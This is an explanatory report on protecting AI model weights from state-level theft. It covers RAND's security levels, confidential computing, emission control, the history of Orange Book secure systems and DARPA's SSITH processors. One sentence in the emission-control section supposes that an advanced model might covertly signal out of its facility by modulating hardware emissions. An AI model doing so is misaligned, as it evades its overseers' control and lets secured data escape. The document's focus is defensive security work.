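# Government research programs that could build top-tier AI weight security

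## What the highest security level demands and what is missing

AI weight security is the protection of trained AI models against theft. A trained model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which hold what it has learned. A computer combines the weights with a user's input to produce an answer. Ordinary corporate security will not keep out the best-equipped intelligence services. Much of the technology that might keep them out began in government research, including processors that resist attack, chips from vetted factories, and software mathematically proven correct. The United States has paid for such work for half a century, and Britain has run one large program. Technology transfer, which means turning this research into products that companies can buy, has gone much less well than the research itself.

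*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, explains why the weights matter more to a thief than anything else an AI company holds. Stealing them gives the thief the results of the computing power, data and engineering that went into training without paying for it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen model, the thief needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. The maker's restrictions and monitoring don't apply to the stolen copy, and nobody can recall it. A company therefore has to protect every copy of the weights, including any on test machines, because a thief needs only one.

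Weights form a single digital object, terabytes in size for the largest models, and hardly anyone needs to read all of it, which helps the defender. Research know-how is harder to lock up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it sits in code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

### Five levels, five attackers

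RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The team used this work to derive five security levels (SL), each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should defeat.

- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
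- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and the company's own disgruntled employees.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, of which the top states can run more than 100 a year.
- SL5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and is much harder to meet. SL2 is mostly good security practice applied without gaps. At SL4, RAND calls for four independent layers of defense and no reliance on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. At SL5, it calls for eight layers and for keeping the weights on a network whose only outside connections are those needed to run the model for users.

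These benchmarks are a compromise among informed guesses. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The definition of SL5 reflects this disagreement by requiring only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most such operations.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, describes the attacker more specifically. It assumes the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. That access probably matters more than the money. RAND notes that a state reuses its stock of undisclosed software flaws and its listening posts across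 operations, so one more theft costs far less than acquiring the means for it.

RAND concluded in a 2024 report that SL5 "is currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led that report, wrote a year later in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes having the tools ready so that a company or government can adopt SL5 quickly if it later decides to, an approach people in the field call optionality.

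The verdict has since changed in one respect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a secure inference data center (SIDC), a purpose-built facility that runs finished models at SL5, and argues that "proven technologies" suffice to build one today. The facility would need fixed software, little connectivity and tightly restricted access. The claim rests on an architecture that has not yet been built, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The proposal also leaves out the case that worries the SL5 Task Force most, a company close to automating its own AI research, which has to train models and experiment on them every day. Nevo's judgment about "full use" still applies to that company. On the present path, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research does, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level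 5 Taskforce*.

### The public bodies involved

A few American institutions recur throughout the history of this technology.

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research, mostly through programs of a few years that outside teams carry out.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own classified systems. It wrote several of the specifications that the SL5 draft borrows.
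- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalog of security controls on which the SL5 draft builds, and issued a draft study of threats and gaps in AI data centers, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with AI companies on testing and standards.
- The Department of Energy's national laboratories, which the government owns and contractors run, have long housed supercomputers and nuclear secrets, and Nevo takes them as the model for future SL5 facilities.

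### What SL5 needs, and who has it

SL5 depends on seven kinds of component, at very different stages of readiness.

| Component | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accelerators that protect weights from their own host | Partly on sale; full independence from the host and resistance to skilled physical attack are still research |
| Tamper-resistant weight modules | Research; the government keeps some relevant techniques to itself |
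| Control of emissions | Shielding on sale, but rare outside classified sites |
| Trusted chip supply | Inspection and testing on sale; the government's trusted factories take only government work |
| Isolated networks | Mostly on sale; the strongest encryptors go only to government and its contractors |
| Vetted staff | Private screening possible; security clearances only through government |
| Verified software | Usable for small components; research for a whole AI system |

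An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), that does the arithmetic of training and running models. It sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, the host, whose large operating system has many places to attack. A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but the accelerator has to decrypt them to compute. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during computation, even from the machine's operator. It works by shrinking the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the system to be secure.

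Thiergart and colleagues propose removing the host from the trusted computing base entirely. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host from accessing accelerator memory while it decrypts them and runs the computation. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. To do this, the chip needs an identity key installed at the factory and support for attestation, which proves to a remote party which chip it is and what firmware it runs. The chip must also encrypt its links to other accelerators, reject unsigned code, and resist tampering.

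NVIDIA's chips provide some of the protection SL5 demands. Blackwell chips encrypt traffic between GPUs, which the previous generation, Hopper, leaves unencrypted. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both generations rely on an Intel or AMD host processor with its own protective features. The SL5 draft objects to this dependence. Thiergart and colleagues also write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is a slight overstatement. NVIDIA's threat model covers "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the wires between chip and memory, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". A state with a billion dollars to spend could mount the sophisticated kind, so the objection still holds for SL5.

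The newest generation, Rubin, which NVIDIA is now shipping in volume, narrows the gap. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one protected domain that spans a rack of 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them. It also describes a Confidential Bare-Metal option, which lets an AI company run its model on dedicated machines in someone else's data center while keeping the data center's owner outside the trusted boundary. This removes one important group of insiders. But the host processors are still inside the protected domain, and NVIDIA makes no claim there about skilled physical attack. Based on NVIDIA's public description, the draft's two main complaints about Blackwell therefore also apply to Rubin.

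A subtler weakness is that an attacker who controls the host may call a series of permitted operations, each harmless on its own, in an order that extracts the weights piece by piece. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find no defense against it in current products. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design whose firmware checks the order of tasks, and in merging many operations into larger units that engineers verify as a whole. Any fix in the chip itself will take years, because designers must settle security features before they send a design to the factory.

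AI companies also use several makes of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by the Substack writer elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPU chips did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic was using TPUs at the time, alongside chips from Amazon and NVIDIA. When weights are held on several kinds of chip, an attacker can target the least secure one.

Tamper-resistant modules would address the physical threat more directly. Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never release it. RAND called in 2024 for a similar device that holds weights and answers queries. This is hard to scale up because a key is a few dozen bytes, while a model needs racks of hot, fast chips. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank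 what the field most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth, which suggests that neither is solved. Some of the necessary knowledge exists in the US government, which has long worked on anti-tamper techniques. These detect, resist or respond to physical attack on a device, for instance by erasing its secrets. Nevo notes that the government has declined to share some of them because they are sensitive.

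Equipment also leaks information through side channels, which are unintended signals in timing, power use, heat or radio emission that an eavesdropper can use to reconstruct what a machine is doing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of such emissions. The SL5 draft requires shielded rooms, filtered power and no wireless devices. For the machines that hold the most sensitive models, it adds shielded racks built to an NSA specification of 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. One reason for the racks is that an advanced model might learn to send messages out by modulating its hardware's emissions. The specifications are public and a company can have such rooms built, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that data center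 standards rarely require adequate emission control outside classified settings. It is unsettled how much emission control SL5 needs. Side-channel attacks were among the topics on which RAND's experts disagreed most, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a weaker specification would be enough for the racks.

The protections described so far assume that no one has tampered with the chip. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture, and altered firmware can have much the same effect. Suppose an adversary alters one accelerator's firmware before delivery, in a way that passes the signature check. The chip reports itself as genuine, receives the key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the host unencrypted. Memory isolation, attestation and encrypted links all fail together because the firmware carries them out, and the shielded walls make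 no difference. Buyers can X-ray samples, test them electrically and screen suppliers. The Defense Department's Trusted Foundry program, which accredits secure chip manufacturers, goes further, but a private company can use it only when working under a government contract, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to help with only some components.

Isolated networks are the most mature part of the list. The draft puts the weights in an enclave within a larger network that has no outside connections, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the enclave, though it sets no threshold. Copying a two-terabyte model through a one-megabit-per-second outlet would take about six months. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, and would still slow theft through the tampered chip just described. It depends on the enclave's legitimate output being small compared with the model, and RAND's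 experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are effective or tolerable.

Links between sites are harder to secure. The draft requires two encryptors from different makers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Preferably these would be devices with the NSA's Type 1 certification, which only the government and its contractors can obtain. The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand the SL5 attacker. For now it forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires bulk transfers to go by encrypted disk, which may rule out training one model across several data centers.

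Personnel security is more a legal problem than a technical one. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with background questionnaires modeled on the government's own form, interviews for the upper tiers, and a rule that nobody is alone in the rooms where protected data is processed. A private employer can do all this, but it cannot search government records the way a clearance investigator can, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors employees. The first open question the draft lists is whether private vetting can ever suffice against a foreign intelligence service with years to recruit or place someone. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts or new legislation.

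The remaining problem is software. Nevo estimates that a leading AI company has up to billions of lines of code, far more than anyone can review by hand. The strongest alternative is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a program or circuit meets a stated specification. It is one route to high assurance, which means strong evidence from proofs, strict design rules and hostile testing that a system meets its security claims. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires formal verification of key hardware, and its 2026 data center design applies it to the protocols that pass data between separate parts of the facility. These pieces are small enough to verify, but the code that trains and serves a frontier model is too large, at least for now. Nevo wants DARPA to run a program specifically for frontier AI systems, with methods that engineers without training in formal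 proof could use. Until then, defenders have to keep the software around the weights small, which is why the draft bans interactive programming inside the enclave and admits only tested and signed code.

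## Why the high-assurance systems of the 1970s to 1990s found no market

The idea of keeping security-critical software small enough to prove correct dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force began funding work on it. Over the next twenty years, military funding led to a mathematical theory of secure computers, a public scheme for rating them, and several machines that earned the highest ratings but attracted very few customers.

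### From the security kernel to the Orange Book

Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, created a security problem for the Air Force. Military sites had previously run classified jobs one after another on machines in locked rooms. On a shared machine, secret data sat in the same memory as programs written by people without clearances. A task force under Willis Ware of RAND reported in 1970 that the technology of the time could not make this safe. Two years later, a panel led by the consultant James Anderson estimated that the lack of secure shared machines cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research program. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that hired attackers almost always got in, and that patched systems were easier to break the next time because the patches introduced new flaws.

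Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the Anderson study, proposed putting every security decision in a small core of the operating system, called the security kernel. The kernel had to check every attempt by a program to read or write data, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyze completely. If it worked, an enemy could write the rest of the operating system and still learn nothing. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a demonstration kernel of about 1,000 instructions that the research organization MITRE built for a minicomputer.

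A proof that a kernel is secure needs a definition of "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE supplied the one that dominated the field. Their model gives every user or running program (a subject) and every file (an object) a level, such as Secret or Top Secret, and imposes two rules:

- No read up: a subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
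- No write down: a subject that can read object A may write to object B only if B's level is at least as high as A's.

The rule against writing down defeats Trojan horses, programs that do their visible job while copying secrets into a file that outsiders can read. The kernel refuses the write, so nobody has to inspect the program for malice. Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a machine starts in a state that is secure in this sense, and every permitted operation keeps it secure, no sequence of operations can make it insecure. An evaluator could therefore check each kind of operation once, without imagining every possible attack.

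Real machines needed exceptions to the rule against writing to a lower classification level. A program that manages printing, for example, has to read Top Secret files and also send Unclassified ones to the printer. Designers made such programs "trusted subjects", exempt from the rule, and then had to justify each exemption. Machines also had covert channels, which are ways to signal that the model does not cover. If a machine blocks changes to a file while someone is reading it, a Trojan horse with access to secrets can leak them by opening and closing an unclassified file in a pattern. An outsider who keeps trying to change the file can read the pattern as ones and zeros. Engineers could slow these channels down, but closing all of them would have crippled the machine.

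The first attempts to build on the theory went badly. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles stopped after verifying 35 to 40 percent of a kernel. In 1982 the Defense Department cancelled Autodin II, a secure military network whose troubles had included a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification". The Air Force's program had lost its funding in 1976. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner attributes that loss largely to senior Air Force executives who believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving.

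Steve Walker, who ran computer security policy at the Pentagon from 1978, then changed the government's approach. It would publish criteria, leave commercial vendors to build products that met them, and evaluate the products free of charge, rather than continue paying contractors to build special secure computers. Walker wanted to house the evaluators at the civilian National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, but NSA director Bobby Inman threatened to go to the President to stop it. The evaluation center opened inside the NSA in 1981. In August 1983 it published its criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of the cover, and in 1985 it became the National Computer Security Center.

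### What the classes required

The Orange Book sorted products into seven classes. The counts below come from Lipner's tally of completed evaluations.

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed every other class | Not counted |
| C1 | Users log in and control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability and audit records | 32 |
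| B1 | Classification labels and enforced rules on reading and writing | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model, structured design, a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal security core, highly resistant to penetration | 5 |
| A1 | Formal proof that the design fits the security model | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, where high assurance begins, and some of those 15 were repeat evaluations of the same products.

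A1 required more evidence than B3 but no additional functions, according to the National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991). The vendor had to write a formal specification of the trusted computing base and use a government-approved proof tool to show that the specification obeyed the security model. The vendor did not have to prove that the program matched the specification. Early drafts had included a higher class, A2, for proof of the code, but the drafting group dropped it as beyond the state of the art.

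The slow pace of proving code explains that decision. Highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day on a network program of just over 4,000 lines, one of the few programs whose code proof had been finished by then. Probably fewer than 200 people had the skills to do this work. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 7 and 20 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines, and every later change to the code would have required more proof.

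Experts disagreed about whether it was worth proving a system's design without also proving its code. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the people who wrote the specification often had no contact with the people who wrote the program. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI answered that proving code is useless when the design is wrong, and that products change too fast for anyone to prove them all the way from design to code. He valued design proofs for finding design flaws early.

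### Three systems that aimed for A1

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) began as an accessory to a secure mainframe that the Air Force never finished. In 1985, SCOMP became the first system to earn an A1 rating. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted programs outside the kernel had about 10,000 more. The proof tools were slow and could not handle the full specification, so engineers did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3. The sales figure and the estimate come from one interview that MacKenzie and Pottinger cite, but the estimate is plausible because buyers would have seen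 no difference in what the two versions did.

In 1981, Digital Equipment Corporation, a leading minicomputer maker, conceived a security kernel for its VAX line. A 1982 feasibility study was favorable, and a prototype ran in 1984. To guard against subversion, the developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. Full testing at customer sites began only in late 1989. By then the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and the hardware it ran on was near the end of its commercial life. To save time the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network, and potential users complained. Customers were also moving from time-sharing to individual workstations.

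Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Lipner, who managed the group and made the decision, judged that the company would lose more by selling the product than by dropping it. Some developers thought there were enough buyers. Nobody can settle the disagreement, because the kernel never went on sale. The field test had gone well and the team was confident of an A1 rating, so the project ended because of the company's forecast of demand rather than a technical failure.

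Blacker, a set of devices to secure the Defense Department's data network, was completed because it did not depend on a market. It had a government sponsor and a known use when the System Development Corporation began work on it in 1984. The company had learned from Autodin II, where programmers could not follow the formal specifications and the code diverged from them. For Blacker, the company taught the programmers the notation and had the proof team check the design documents and the code. The team wrote and proved each specification about three times on average before it had the right level of detail. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

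### How the market failed

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle, which the evidence from vendors and evaluators fills out:

1. A vendor spends years building a demonstrably secure system, and the evaluators spend more years checking it.
2. Ordinary computers improve in the meantime, so the rated product comes out on old hardware and without current features.
3. Buyers who had asked for high assurance waive or dilute the requirement and take a cheaper, newer machine.
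4. The vendor sells few copies.
5. Each copy has to carry a larger share of the development cost, so the price stays high and the vendor has little money for a quicker successor. The next buyer has even more reason to waive the requirement.

The delay in step 1 had much to do with wording. The Orange Book used terms that its own writers found they often understood differently. The center's evaluators settled disputes through formal interpretations, which took from weeks to years. Schaefer, who was the center's chief scientist, recalls that these usually added requirements. Vendors could not predict the outcome. An early draft had named IBM's access-control product RACF as a model for class C2, yet in 1984 the center gave it only C1. Lipner remembers the reason as a failure to clear data left behind by deleted files, while Schaefer remembers it as an option to switch off the audit log. Schaefer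 writes that interpretation sometimes took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor cancelled the product.

Evaluation caused only part of the delay. Digital took eight years to get from the idea to a full field test, and its system had not yet been rated.

Obsolescence also made a rating less useful. By the time the center finished an evaluation, the rated version was usually several releases behind the one on sale. The National Research Council pointed out that none of the computers rated by 1991 included network software in the evaluated product. A customer who connected one to a network formally voided its rating.

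The government's behavior as a buyer supports step 3. A Honeywell developer recalled requests for bids that implied a need for strong security and then dropped it. When Multics, Honeywell's time-sharing system, was the only product rated B2, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, calling the requirement anticompetitive. Other offices demanded A1 for uses where B1 would have been enough. Schaefer could not persuade the evaluation center's own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product from the center's list.

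The best figures for the fixed costs behind step 5 come from LOCK, a later government-funded system built using A1 methods. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, put the work on its trusted computing base at 211,000 hours, or roughly 100 person-years. Spread over 30 machines, about the number of SCOMPs sold, that would be about 7,000 hours per machine. Schell objected that LOCK's numbers were nothing like those of other A1 projects such as Blacker, but had no documentation.

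### Which causes mattered most

Demand was probably weak because the systems were designed around military secrecy rules that did not fit what other customers needed. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to data than about preventing disclosure, and they had no system of clearances for a computer to enforce. They also did not expect to face the attackers that worried the Pentagon. The Orange Book tied assurance to functions, so a customer who wanted strong evidence that a simple product was secure also had to accept labels and levels. European criteria later separated assurance from functions. Even military users struggled with the rules. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure messaging, a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model proved almost unusable. Without commercial customers, vendors could sell only to the government, which Lipner concludes was too small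 a market to change how they built products. Lipner has a stake in that explanation, having cancelled the VAX kernel because of it, but SCOMP's sales also support it.

Export controls shrank an already small market. The State Department restricted B3 and A1 operating systems so tightly that Digital expected to lose sales even to close NATO allies, which contributed to the decision to cancel its system. Besides hiding the designs from scrutiny, the government had a motive to keep secure computers out of foreign hands, because they would have made American spying harder. But export controls don't explain why American agencies, which were not subject to them, waived their own requirements.

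The conflict inside the NSA also did damage. The agency's communications-security staff, who protected codes and cipher machines, worked in secret and told contractors exactly what to build. Computer security had grown up in universities, and its practitioners published their work. Some asked why a provably secure system needed to be secret. Walker had won a promise that the center would stay separate from the communications-security side, but the NSA merged the two functions in 1985 and absorbed the center's research and evaluation work in 1990. Blacker, which needed both kinds of security, had both unclassified and Secret specifications, and its developers had to wait until 1992 to publish a paper they had presented in 1988. The center also made the developers of approved proof tools convert them to run on Multics as the rest of the field was moving to individual machines, and the tools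 then came under export controls. Walker thought this nearly killed the technology. All of this raised the cost of reaching A1, though neither SCOMP nor the VAX kernel clearly failed because of it.

The slowness of formal proof had a limited effect on sales. It explains why class A2 never existed, but A1 required proof only of the design, and the VAX kernel reached its field test before its formal specification was complete. A faster prover would have cut costs, but it would not have given Honeywell's customers a reason to pay for A1.

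Schaefer puts more weight on the evaluation process, arguing that uncertainty about its cost and length drove vendors away. This deserves some credence because it is criticism of Schaefer's own institution. The two explanations fit together, since either a larger market or quicker evaluations might have kept vendors building these systems.

### The success at the lower levels

The center had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to higher levels, but Smith found that very few products changed their assurance level between 1984 and 2006. In the late 1980s the center adopted a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The center and its successors completed 20 evaluations of all classes through 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, most of them at C2 or B1.

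The rule worked because vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation. A government office could hardly buy a major commercial system that lacked the rating, and every other customer got the same features. Access controls and the other C2 functions are now ordinary. Lipner considers this the program's best claim to success, but leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway. Lipner judges the program negatively overall because so much research and vendor effort went into labels, models and documents that customers did not want. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were also finding that evaluated products held up no better under attack than others.

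A few high-assurance systems did last. An updated SCOMP was still on sale in 2014. A mail guard built on LOCK, which passed email between classified and less classified networks, was reportedly still running in military command centers around 2007. It never completed its A1 evaluation because the NSA, which had ordered the system, was not prepared to pay for that step. The mail guard and Blacker each did one narrow job for a customer that had no ordinary substitute.

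### Which causes would recur for AI

The mismatch over secrecy mostly disappears for an AI company protecting its weights, because the company wants confidentiality. Its rule is also simpler than the military's, since nobody may copy the weights out. Enforcing that rule calls for high assurance of a simple function, a combination that the Orange Book ruled out. An old difficulty remains because the software that runs a model reads the secret weights and writes answers to users who must not have the weights. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the software writes down, so it has to be a trusted subject, like the program that managed the printer. A proven kernel underneath it would not be enough to keep the weights in.

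Unit cost also looks better, but only if the protection is part of the standard product, as C2 features were. AI companies are few, but they buy accelerators by the hundred thousand. Spread over 100,000 chips, LOCK's 211,000 hours would come to about two hours per chip. A special chip for a few SL5 sites would have the same problem as SCOMP, with development costs spread over few units.

The VAX kernel's customers would have given up networking and other features they relied on. A facility that only runs finished AI models gives up less, because it has a fixed job, much as Blacker did. Training and research are closer to the old time-sharing problem, because staff constantly bring in new code. Of all the old causes, obsolescence is the most certain to return, because specialized hardware ages quickly. NVIDIA has gone from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin in about four years, so an evaluation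 as long as Blacker's would end after the chip had been replaced twice.

Evaluators could limit the problem by concentrating on a small security component that stays the same from one generation of chips to the next. Modern proof methods make that more practical than it was in 1985. In 1991, the National Research Council suggested another remedy, which was to have the design independently reviewed before release and evaluate the implementation in the field afterwards. Evaluating after release is riskier for weights than for most data, because fixing a flaw does not recover a model already stolen through it.

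Export controls and secrecy depend on government policy. Controls would not stop American AI companies from buying American hardware, but a chipmaker that sells worldwide might leave out a feature that would bring its whole product under stricter rules. Secrecy also persists in communications security, where most companies still cannot get the NSA's best encryptors or some anti-tamper techniques.

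The hardest cause to remove is the waived requirement. Government offices in the 1980s had money and a stated need, but they still took the newer machine. AI companies have far more money, but they compete on speed, and using a chip one generation behind may hurt them more than it hurt a military office. The vendor's position is also worse if a company only wants the option to adopt SL5 later, because that company has no reason to place an order now. Blacker's developers had a committed customer from the start, and a few large AI companies, or the government, could give a vendor the same commitment. A rule that bound every competitor would also remove the advantage of waiving the requirement. The government's experience suggests that the products have to come first. Its C2 rule held because many vendors could meet it, while the Air Force's attempt to require B2 failed because only one could.

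## DARPA's SSITH program and how its processors block software attacks

Makers of ordinary software fix flaws one at a time, often after someone has found a way to exploit them. The builders of the 1980s high-assurance systems tried to avoid this by proving a small kernel correct. In April 2017, DARPA tried another approach with the System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH) program. Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. DARPA assumed that software would continue to have flaws and funded processors designed to stop attackers from exploiting them. In *Baking Hack Resistance Directly into Hardware* (2017), DARPA asked whether hardware could do more of the security work that designers had left to software.

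### The weaknesses DARPA wanted to remove

A patch removes one known flaw. A rule built into the processor can block every flaw of the same kind, including those that only the attacker knows about. This would help against leading intelligence agencies, which keep stocks of undisclosed flaws. The program's web page, DARPA's *SSITH*, lists seven classes of weakness:

- Buffer errors: a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for a piece of data.
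- Information leakage: a program reveals data it should keep private.
- Resource management errors: a program mishandles memory or another resource, for instance by using memory it has already given up.
- Numeric errors: a calculation goes wrong, for instance because the result is too big for the space that holds it.
- Injection: an attacker sends data that the machine then runs as instructions.
- Permissions, privileges and access control: a program reaches memory or functions it has no right to use.
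- Hardware implementation errors: the chip's own design has a flaw.

Most of these weaknesses begin as programming mistakes. DARPA called them hardware weaknesses because an ordinary processor carries out the harmful instruction without checking it, and a different processor could block it. The list also varied. *System Security Integrated Through Hardware and Firmware* (Salmon, 2017), a presentation to prospective contractors, listed cryptographic errors instead of hardware implementation errors. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reports that Keith Rebello, who later ran the program, did the same.

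Salmon used a public database of 6,488 vulnerabilities recorded in 2015 to estimate SSITH's potential effect. In 43 percent of them, about 2,800, software exploited a weakness in hardware. Another 37 percent involved software alone, which SSITH did not try to address. Salmon projected that the program's processors would have prevented 31 percent of all the recorded vulnerabilities and "addressed" another 12 percent, but did not explain the difference. Even complete success would have left more than half of that year's vulnerabilities unaddressed.

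### Money, schedule and targets

SSITH was a medium-sized program, with about $71 million budgeted or requested for fiscal years 2017 through 2020. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11 million for 2017 and $18.5 million for 2018, and its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $22.8 million for 2019 and a request for $19 million for 2020. Individual awards were modest. Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, won a contract worth up to $9.8 million if it met its milestones.

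Salmon planned three phases, lasting 15, 12 and 12 months. In the first, the teams would use simulations to show that their ideas were feasible. In the other two, they would put their designs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that engineers can reconfigure to imitate a new processor without manufacturing it, and hired hackers would attack the results. DARPA supplied three basic processors to modify, from a small embedded one with about 300,000 transistors to a fast one with 25 million. All three used RISC-V, an instruction set (the list of operations that software can tell a processor to perform) that anyone may build on.

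The program's targets allowed the protections to slow the processor by less than 10 percent and enlarge the chip's circuits by less than 30 percent. The power target is less clear, because Salmon's list of goals seems to allow no increase, yet Salmon described as encouraging an early BAE Systems simulation in which the design used up to 10 percent more power. That design also had roughly double the circuit area, so the area target was demanding. DARPA didn't say in its announcements of the results whether the finished designs met these targets.

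### One attack on four processors

The four designs that DARPA later opened to public attack work in very different ways. A buffer overflow, the most familiar buffer error, shows the differences. Suppose a server program reads a user name into a buffer, a 64-byte block of memory reserved for the name. Just past the buffer, the program stores an 8-byte return address, the location of the instruction to run after it has read the name. The program is written in C, which does not check whether data fits in the buffer.

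1. The attacker sends 72 bytes instead of a short name.
2. The first 64 bytes fill the buffer, and the last 8 overwrite the return address with a location the attacker has chosen.
3. When the program finishes reading the name, the processor jumps to that location and runs whatever instructions it finds there.

The attacker can now do anything the program was allowed to do, including reading model weights if the program had access to them.

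#### CHERI: pointers with bounds

A pointer is a number that gives the location of something in memory. On an ordinary processor, it doesn't specify how much memory the program may access from there. SRI International and the University of Cambridge designed Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI), which replaces the pointer with a "capability", a 128-bit value containing the address, the limits of the region the program may use, and the operations the program may perform there.

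In the example, the capability for the buffer covers exactly 64 bytes. The processor checks every write against those limits, so trying to write a 65th byte causes an error and the return address stays intact.

A program can narrow the limits of a capability it holds but can never widen them. To prevent an attacker from forging a capability with wider limits, the hardware keeps one extra bit, a tag, for each piece of memory that can hold a capability. Software cannot set the tag directly, and any ordinary write to that memory clears it. The return address is itself a capability on a CHERI machine, so an attacker who found another way to overwrite it would clear its tag, and the processor would not jump to the new address.

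Programmers can also use capabilities to divide a large program, such as an operating system, into compartments that can each access only their own memory. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one compartment can then access only what that compartment can.

The idea of capabilities dates from the 1970s, but DARPA's *SSITH Technology* explains that earlier versions required entirely new software or complex, slow hardware. CHERI runs existing C programs with small changes, although engineers must adapt the processor, the compiler and the operating system to it. Work on CHERI began well before SSITH, with money from two earlier DARPA programs. Peter Neumann of SRI, one of the project's leaders, had defended design proofs in the Orange Book years.

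CHERI's designers also used proof to establish what testing could not. The design's central security property is that no sequence of instructions, however malicious, lets a program gain capabilities it was not given, except through a few defined ways of passing control to other code. Members of the team described on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, how they proved this for Morello, a CHERI prototype that the chip designer Arm built under a British program. The specification ran to 62,000 lines. Two people did the main proof in about 24 person-months, after some 23 person-months of preparation. They found three errors that would have violated this property, and Arm corrected them before manufacturing the chip.

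Like an A1 proof, this one covers the design but not its implementation. The team said a proof of the chip's actual circuits was beyond the state of the art. The proof also excludes timing and power side channels, and it assumes that the operating system manages memory addresses correctly.

#### Morpheus: pointers that keep changing

The University of Michigan's Morpheus processor makes buffer overflows hard to exploit. It encrypts every pointer, including the return address. If an attacker overwrites the return address with an unencrypted one, the processor decrypts it into a meaningless number and the program probably crashes. To succeed, the attacker needs to know how the machine currently encrypts addresses and where it has placed its code and data.

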